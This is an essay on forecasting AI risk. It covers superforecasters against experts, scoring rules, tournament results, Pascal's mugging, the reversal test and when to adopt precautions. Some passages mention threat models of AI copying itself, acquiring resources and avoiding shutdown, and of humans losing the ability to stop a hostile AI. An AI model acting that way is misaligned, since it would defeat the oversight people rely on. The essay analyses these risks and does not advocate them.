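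Statistical models beat both groups. *book review expert political judgment* (2019) quotes Tetlock's finding that the best human forecasters struggled to predict more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the best models averaged 47%. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins concludes that observers who know how often each outcome usually occurs should just predict the most common one.

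The way forecasts are scored helps to explain this. The Brier score squares the difference between a forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a kind of event happens 2% of the time. A forecaster who always says 2% has an average penalty of about 0.02. A forecaster who says 20% because of an alarming story that carries no real information has an average penalty of 0.052. Moving away from the usual frequency lowers a forecaster's average penalty only if they know something that the frequency leaves out.

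From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament, which Tetlock's team won. Each year the team picked out its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called *superforecasters*, and they did just as well the next year instead of falling back towards the average. The team also found that reacting too little to news was a bigger problem than reacting too much, so even on ordinary questions forecasters stayed too close to what they already believed.

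AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most of the tournament's questions were about events a month to a year away, and that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Success on such questions is weak evidence that someone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, or can predict much about the year 2100.

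### A rule that is right 99.9% of the time

In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a security guard at a pillow shop who stops investigating noises because they are almost always the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would be just as useful. Alexander also imagines a futurist who dismisses every predicted upheaval and ends up with the best score in the field.

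The essay's longest example is an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's experts study the lava and occasionally report that it looks odd. Others secretly consult a rock with "The volcano is not erupting" written on it. Every false alarm embarrasses the first group. After 500 years, the queen's successors have only the second group left to advise them, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

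We could learn little about the experts' skill from a long period without eruptions. With those odds, there is a 61% chance of 500 years without an eruption, whoever gives the advice. Suppose the honest experts see warning signs before every eruption and in 1% of other years. By Bayes' rule, they should give a 9% chance of an eruption whenever the signs appear. Over 1,000 years with one eruption and about ten false alarms, their Brier penalties would add up to 0.91, while those of an expert who always said zero would add up to 1. Before the eruption, the rock's followers would have a perfect record, and even after it the scores would be close, although only the honest experts could have given anyone a reason to leave the island.

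Alexander also worries about false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may consult several experts, find that they all agree, and become 99.999% sure. That increase would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100, but experts who only repeat the rule the person started with provide no evidence.

However, the essay assumes that the honest experts' warnings are informative, though the experts admit that the lava always looks weird in some way. If they raised the alarm equally often in dangerous and safe years, people would do better to rely on the rock. We can test whether forecasters who favour the status quo recognize exceptions only on questions where something unusual happened, and recent progress in AI provides some.

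### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works with the economist Ezra Karger, ran a tournament to compare superforecasters directly with subject experts. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October and had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts. They answered questions about threats from AI, nuclear war and disease, along with dozens of nearer-term questions.

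Karger explained the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read other teams' forecasts. They could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. Teammates voted for the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

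By the end, the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters gave 2% and the experts 12%. The two groups gave nearly the same estimate, around 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so the experts were not more worried about every risk. Both groups could use the geological record to estimate how often large asteroids hit, but they had no comparable record for AI.

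The superforecasters doubted radical economic change as well as extinction. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate was a 3.75% chance that world output would be more than 15% above its previous peak in at least one year by 2070.

Over four months of argument, the AI experts lowered their probability of extinction from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points narrowed only because the experts moved towards the superforecasters, who moved slightly away from them. Karger warned that news during the tournament, such as the growing attention to AI safety, might explain the experts' shift better than the superforecasters' arguments do.

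Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the stalemate puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already thought, which is easier when the answer is decades away. In support of the second explanation, Karger and colleagues note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others would be. The first finding is ambiguous, though, because someone who correctly expected AI progress to accelerate would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the end of the century.

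Participants who commented on the announcement gave more practical reasons, including slow written exchanges and teams of mostly anonymous strangers. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Selection also affected the superforecaster group, since three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

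Very low forecasts also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The Institute asked members of the public the same question, and they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. After seeing a list of rare events with their true probabilities, the same people gave a median of 1 in 30 million. When researchers removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up survey, several people picked the lowest number that remained. As of 2024 nobody had tried this with superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Until someone does, it is unclear how literally to take the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.01%.

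### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to four advances in AI that actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
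| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The four results were far from independent, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them. It is safer to treat them as one surprise, which favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by perhaps between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

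Forecasters had been surprised before, in contests to predict AI test scores that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began running in 2021. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, and did so again the following year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that the experts underestimated progress more than the other forecasters did. The two accounts disagree about who did worst, but both report that progress was faster than either group expected.

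On climate technology, the forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, far below the superforecasters' forecast of 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions because they expected less progress than the experts did.

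Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

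These two formulas are easy to confuse because both assume that the world will carry on as it has, but for a quantity that is growing exponentially they soon give very different answers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who described a similar split in March 2020. "Growthers" extended the curve of COVID-19 cases and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why, and Cowen cited Tetlock's research as a point in their favour. The growthers were right. However, they were extending a visible trend with a well-understood cause, so they had to rely on theory much less than someone predicting an intelligence explosion does.

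The scoring did not show whose long-range views deserve more trust. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had a correlation close to zero with all their estimates of AI risk. Earlier, the participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts had given lower estimates of risk, which seemed to favour the sceptics, but the accuracy scores have not confirmed this. The next large batch of questions can be scored in 2030. It includes whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

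### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the Institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100, and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants had been suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the two groups read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

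The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to political and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the stalemate.

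The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring their estimates of the risk closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Despite arguments that such a finding was coming, the sceptics gave it a chance of around 1%. They said that it would raise their estimate of the risk roughly tenfold, to 1%.

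Both groups expected AI to become extremely capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Their status quo prior was therefore much more about how fast radical change would come than about whether it would ever come.

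The Institute attributed much of the remaining disagreement to the groups' different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to many large mammals after humans reached their continents. Neither group adopted the other's reference class after eight weeks of discussion. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The Institute chose participants for their strong disagreement, so the result may not apply to people with milder views.

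### What people expected of 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest tested people with the opposite leaning. It asked 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
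| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

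A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on the first six measures, but on the last it would have easily beaten the median forecast. The respondents expected the public to become as worried about AI as they were, which did not happen.

Some of the survey's starting values were out of date. A new OpenAI model reached 24% on FrontierMath while the survey was still open, and the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. But even from that higher figure, revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. Many respondents had assumed that it would double or triple, though they were already more optimistic about AI progress than nearly anyone else.

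Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the test scores slightly better than those who expected them earlier, though the difference could easily have been chance. Someone can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about what they mean for the rest of the world.

### Solved theorems and ordinary growth

By December 2026 the gap between what AI could do and its effect on the economy had grown much wider. In September, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents had found the solution in 88 hours (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*, Live Science, September 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

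The main economic figures looked familiar. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). That is fast, but the country has often grown as fast before, and some of the growth came from building AI infrastructure rather than using it. The rise in output per hour over the past year was at the low end of its recent range, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026).

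The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had expected a gap of this kind. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a new ability changes the economy only after companies have built products with it, reorganized their work and dealt with regulators. They found, for example, that most systems for predicting outcomes such as reoffending still used decades-old statistical methods. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this came to at most 3.5% of working hours. They also think that AI learns slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. A program could master chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because each stage had to be safe enough for real roads. Mathematics is more like chess in this respect, because a computer can check proofs and a wrong one harms nobody.

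The AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, interprets the same facts differently. It argues that the most eager users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI system, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. More importantly, the group's forecast depends on what happens inside AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and quick to use their own models, so AI research could speed up enormously while hospitals and factories changed slowly. In 2025 the group expected AI to begin improving itself in this way within two to ten years.

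Both accounts would lead us to expect ordinary growth in 2026, so it is weak evidence for either. AI's results in mathematics are harder for Kapoor and Narayanan to reconcile with their view. They wrote that AI could far outperform people, as it does in chess, on relatively few real-world mental tasks, and research mathematics now looks like one of them. They can reply that their argument is about economic effects, which proofs alone do not produce. The AI Futures Project complains that they never say when transformative AI might come, which makes this part of their view difficult to test.

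Kapoor and Narayanan did make one prediction that researchers can score. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because skilled humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level, and pointed out that someone writing in 1980 might have placed it at the level of professional pundits. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus and found a statistical tie, with the people ahead by 0.26 points a question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far. It will have been wrong if AI pulls clearly ahead, but their explanation will look much stronger if AI stops improving at around this level.

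### Which growth forecasts can already be tested

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, the lowest forecast implies an economy about 1% larger after ten years than it would be without AI, and the highest implies one about 13 times as large.

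The economist Daron Acemoglu, near the bottom of the range, expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Near the top, scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek reach growth of 18% a year, about 250 times as much. AI Frontiers gives the difference as 25-fold, but it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's yearly rate.

Growth statistics can test very little of this range so far. They rule out explosive growth in 2026, but the forecasters at the top of the range predicted a later acceleration. An extra 0.1% a year is too small to detect, because statisticians often revise growth estimates by more than that. The middle of the range will become testable first. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while models from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, give barely 0.5. If 1.5 points of last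 year's 2.1% productivity growth had come from AI, productivity would have grown by only 0.6% without it. That seems low, though a single year cannot refute a forecast for a decade.

The assumptions behind the forecasts are easier to check. Acemoglu thinks AI will mostly automate "easy" tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Others doubt that companies will adopt AI quickly or that it can automate discovery. In May 2026 AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics on all three points. Fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had adopted AI, pay gaps between occupations were not narrowing, and research was not becoming more productive.

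The last of these judgements already needs revising. AI Frontiers proposed watching for research output that grows with computing power instead of the number of researchers, and that is now happening in mathematics. This growth also counts against part of Acemoglu's distinction, because a proof has a clear measure of success but there is no simple method for finding one. Most research that raises living standards, such as drug development, still depends on experiments that take time and can fail for reasons no computer can check in advance.

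The evidence from the labour market is more ambiguous. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026, and that the year was on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Labour's share should fall if machines are replacing workers, but it can also fall when profits rise for other reasons. Pay by occupation would help to distinguish these explanations. If AI is taking over only easy tasks, copywriters' pay should fall relative to that of nurses and teachers, but if it is progressing to hard tasks, the gap should close.

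## Whether a low probability justifies ignoring the claim

A person can give a prediction a low probability without planning as if it were certainly false. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, for example, treats predictions of massive change within a few years as unrealistic, but finds a strong case that within 50 years AI and robots will be able to do almost anything people can. It therefore calls for society to monitor progress and build institutions that could cope with such a change.

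In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who expects AI to start improving itself within a year, yet puts the chance that it will wipe out humanity by 2050 at "literally zero". Narayanan argues that no single AI could take control of the future in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. That is a reason for a low estimate, but zero is a much stronger claim. By Bayes' rule, zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could raise the estimate, and no precaution against extinction would be worth any money.

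### The decision threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which otherwise has a probability p. Without the precaution, the average loss is p × L. The precaution is worth taking if this is more than its cost:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the precaution costs 1 (C) and the disaster would cause a loss of 200 (L), the precaution is worth buying when the probability of disaster is above 1/200, or 0.5%. Without the precaution, someone who puts the probability at 1% faces an average loss of 2, and someone who puts it at 30% faces an average loss of 60. Both should buy the precaution, although the first thinks the disaster will almost certainly not happen. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% faces an average loss of 0.2 and should not buy it.

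In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity, and AI experts gave 12%. Both estimates are above the 0.5% threshold, so both groups should have bought this precaution. They would have disagreed about one that worked only against extinction, because the superforecasters put that risk at 0.38% and the experts at 3%. The economist Noah Smith once gave a figure of 0.1%, and in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira announces a tenfold rise. If it started from 0.1%, Smith's estimate is now 1%, which is above the threshold even though he still thinks the disaster very unlikely.

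Most precautions remove only part of a danger. If a precaution removes a share r, the condition becomes p > C / (r × L). With r at 10%, the threshold in the example rises from 0.5% to 5%, which is between the superforecasters' estimate of 2% and the experts' 12%. A higher cost also raises the threshold. Sceptics and believers can therefore agree on inexpensive, effective measures, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, and still disagree about halting AI development.

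They may also disagree about whether a measure helps at all. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that if the leading AI companies paused on their own, their rivals would catch up and the whole industry would take more risks. If so, r is negative, and a higher estimate of the danger is a reason against such a pause.

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone can supply a useful value of p. He thinks most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble without radical technological change, and that AI will end it, but he doubts every particular story about what comes next. Nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would lead to, from the scientific revolution to the spread of Lenin's and Hitler's writings.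 Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" and treats human extinction as one distant possibility among many.

He also distrusts how people argue themselves into pessimism. Describing how something could be destroyed is easier than describing how a complicated society would adapt, so people who reason about the future from scratch will become more pessimistic the longer they continue. If that happens whether or not the danger is real, pessimistic arguments have a likelihood ratio close to one.

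Cowen's other main point is that nobody can choose to keep the world as it is. He thinks the calm period is ending anyway, so a society that refused AI would face other upheavals without AI's benefits. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on making AI systems do what people intend and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, we would have no idea what to expect, but we would not conclude that we were safe.

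Alexander considers three ways to repair the argument. The first is to point out that none of a hundred or so major inventions has caused human extinction. But Alexander can cite about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species appeared and, on his account, wiped out its predecessor, so this is reference class tennis again. The second is to say that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, since the aliens might be scientists or missionaries, or might have died long ago. But listing 99 harmless outcomes does not reduce the probability of the harmful one to 1%, because anyone can lengthen the list by splitting an outcome in two. The third is to treat anything unproven as false, as some doctors did when they said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question. In 2023, Alexander estimated a 33% chance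 that AI would cause human extinction.

He is right that ignorance alone cannot justify a low probability, but it cannot justify a high one either. Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This rule has the same flaw as counting outcomes. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will hardly matter" cannot each have a 50% chance, because no two can both be true.

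The starship also differs from AI in a way that helps Cowen's argument. It is coming whatever we do, but people are choosing to build AI, and that choice should depend on the alternatives. If advanced AI raised the chance of a catastrophe this century from 5% to 6%, its benefits might well justify the added risk. If it raised the chance from 5% to 30%, they probably would not. Cowen's point about stasis is a good one, but using it to make decisions requires rough probabilities, which radical agnostics refuse to give.

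In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, published on For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that AI development is already under way and asks what people can do to make it go well. He adds that Cowen called recent AI progress unpredictable, though some of the people now worried about controlling AI had predicted it correctly. In 2026 Cowen wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. If so, trying to stop it would achieve little however great the danger, but trying to make it safer might still be worthwhile.

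Cowen has also challenged the worriers to bet. A put option pays its owner if prices fall below a set level, and options that pay only in a crash are cheap. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he argues that in most disaster scenarios, trouble becomes obvious while people can still collect their winnings. Worriers could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such options. Since few do, he suspects they don't really expect things to get that bad.

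Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that people who worry about AI expect it to transform the economy and also see some chance that it will kill everyone. The risk of extinction drives their policy advice, but their investment advice, which has mostly been to buy, depends mainly on the economic transformation they expect. The decision threshold supports this answer. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance over 20 years and thinks that one in five paths to it includes a crash while markets still work. The chance of a payout is then about 0.1% a year, so options that cost $1 would have to pay about $1,000 to break even. Cowen's challenge is harder to answer for people who expect a long series of visible disasters before extinction.

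### Pascal's mugging

The threshold C/L falls as the loss grows, which can make the rule absurd. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people unless you hand over five dollars. If you give the story one chance in a trillion, the average loss is 1,000 lives, so paying seems worthwhile. If you lower the probability, the stranger can name a bigger number, so a liar could exploit anyone who followed the rule strictly by making the threat large enough.

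A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, made a similar complaint about AI risk. When someone asked for evidence that AI could not develop a kind of intelligence as far above ours as ours is above that of animals, the reader answered that alien warships might be on their way to demolish the Earth, and that rapid development of AI might be our only hope. The reader then asked, "Are you willing to take that chance?" This invented danger is a reason to speed AI up, but someone else could just as easily invent one that is a reason to slow it down, so dangers supported only by imagination give no guidance. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* likens the campaign about AI risk to Pascal's wager and defends giving the danger a very low probability.

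One proposal is to ignore any probability below a fixed cutoff. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But whether a danger falls below the cutoff depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If a 1% danger could come about in 200 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, people who judged each way separately would ignore the whole danger.

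Another proposal is to cap how much any outcome can matter, so that the mugger gains nothing by naming bigger numbers. But near the cap, saving another billion lives would add almost no value. Hanson suggested lowering the probability in proportion to the number of people whose fate supposedly depends on you, since very few people can be in such a position. This offsets the size of the mugger's threat, but like MacAskill's tiny prior, it could also lead people to reject good evidence of a real emergency.

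Karnofsky has argued that estimates of enormous value should shrink towards ordinary values when little evidence supports them. This gives us a reason to dismiss Pascal's mugger, who offers no evidence, while still taking a well-supported warning seriously. But it doesn't specify exactly when a claim can be ignored, and two people can disagree about how well supported a warning is. Some philosophers think every rule for ignoring tiny probabilities has consequences as strange as the mugging itself, and accept that a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss should sometimes decide what we do.

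Most estimates in the AI debate are too high to raise this problem. An American has roughly a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, and nobody considers wearing a seat belt a case of Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction implies an expected loss of about 30 million of the eight billion people alive, without counting trillions of possible future people. A programme that cut this risk by a hundredth would save about 300,000 lives in expectation.

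The true probability could still be far smaller, since very low estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. A precaution can also have a tiny effect on a substantial danger. One donor may change the chance of disaster by less than one in a billion, but one voter's effect on many elections is also that small, and a government could have a much larger effect. The comparison with Pascal is fairest when an advocate relies on trillions of future lives to make up for a tiny chance of success.

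### The reversal test

People may also dismiss a change because they like things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and so did 58% of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6% of either group chose the other group's service.

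Bostrom and Ord propose a test for people who think that changing some quantity would make the world worse. Such people should ask whether a change in the opposite direction would also make it worse. If so, they should explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few levels can be, so if they have no explanation, we should suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe way to raise human intelligence. Most people who oppose it would also oppose lowering intelligence, so they have to explain why the present level is better than a higher or lower one.

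Opponents could answer that any change has drawbacks of its own. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent treatment would raise intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, which suggests that the higher level of intelligence was better all along.

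These tests apply to preferences, not predictions. A forecaster can reasonably expect that economic growth will neither rise to 30% a year nor fall to minus 10%, because things often stay close to where they are. But someone who thinks 3% growth is better than both 2% and 4% needs to explain why. The reversal test therefore cannot show that a status quo prior is too strong, and can at most reveal a preference that might be distorting someone's forecast.

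The reversal test also works less well for radical change. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that its verdict is less definite when the change is very large, because a large change spans a wider range of values, which is more likely to contain the best one. Someone can consistently want somewhat better AI and dread AI that surpasses everyone at everything. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

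A preference for existing arrangements is reasonable if the burden of changing them would outweigh the improvement, which may be why the United States has not switched to metric units. Risk can also justify it, but only if the expected losses from the change exceed the expected gains. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because the results could also be better than anyone imagined. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) defends a further reason, drawn from the philosopher G. A. Cohen: we have some reason to keep valuable things that exist, even if we could replace them with something equally good or better, much as a parent would not exchange a child for a more talented one. Someone who values our present way of life can therefore consistently oppose both higher and lower intelligence, if either would destroy it. Nebel adds that other considerations may outweigh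 this reason.

### What waiting costs

Sceptics often propose waiting for better evidence, which can be the best policy even for someone above the threshold. Return to the precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 200. Suppose that a warning sign always appears if the danger is real, and in one case in ten if it is not. People who wait will buy the precaution only when they see the sign, but the sign may come too late for the precaution to work. The table gives the average cost of each policy, counting both precautions and losses:

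| Probability of the loss | Act now | Wait; the sign always comes in time | Wait; it comes too late one time in ten | Wait; it comes too late half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.19 | 2.2 | 10.1 |

If the sign always comes in time, both people should wait, because they will probably never need to pay. If the sign might come late, the person at 1% should wait unless the chance of that is above about 45%, and the person at 10% should wait unless it is above about 4%. The two can therefore agree that the precaution is worth buying but disagree about when to buy it.

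In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the time between AI becoming able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and humans losing the ability to stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. If people took the first of these events as their warning sign and needed ten years to respond, they would have an even chance of being too late. If they prepared in advance so that they needed only three years, the chance would fall to one in four, and the person at 1% could reasonably wait for the warning sign.

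In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, does not expect evidence to settle the basic disagreements about AI while there is still time to change course, so he wants to pause its development now. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Decker, in a post sponsored by an AI company, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If Decker is right, people have some time to gather evidence before adopting a measure, provided they could still put it in place before the danger arrived.

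Pausing AI development is a form of waiting, and it has downsides too. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that heavy investment drives current progress and would be hard to restart once it stopped. wolajacy thinks a pause now would probably mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But wolajacy also expects computer chips to keep improving in the long run, so a pause might leave people another chance to build it, while extinction would not.

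Waiting also works only if somebody is looking for the evidence. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise would have raised their estimate from 0.12% to about 1% if an evaluator had found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If the precaution is worth taking only above 0.5%, they should decline it today and adopt it after such a finding. Until then, they have good reason to help fund the evaluator.
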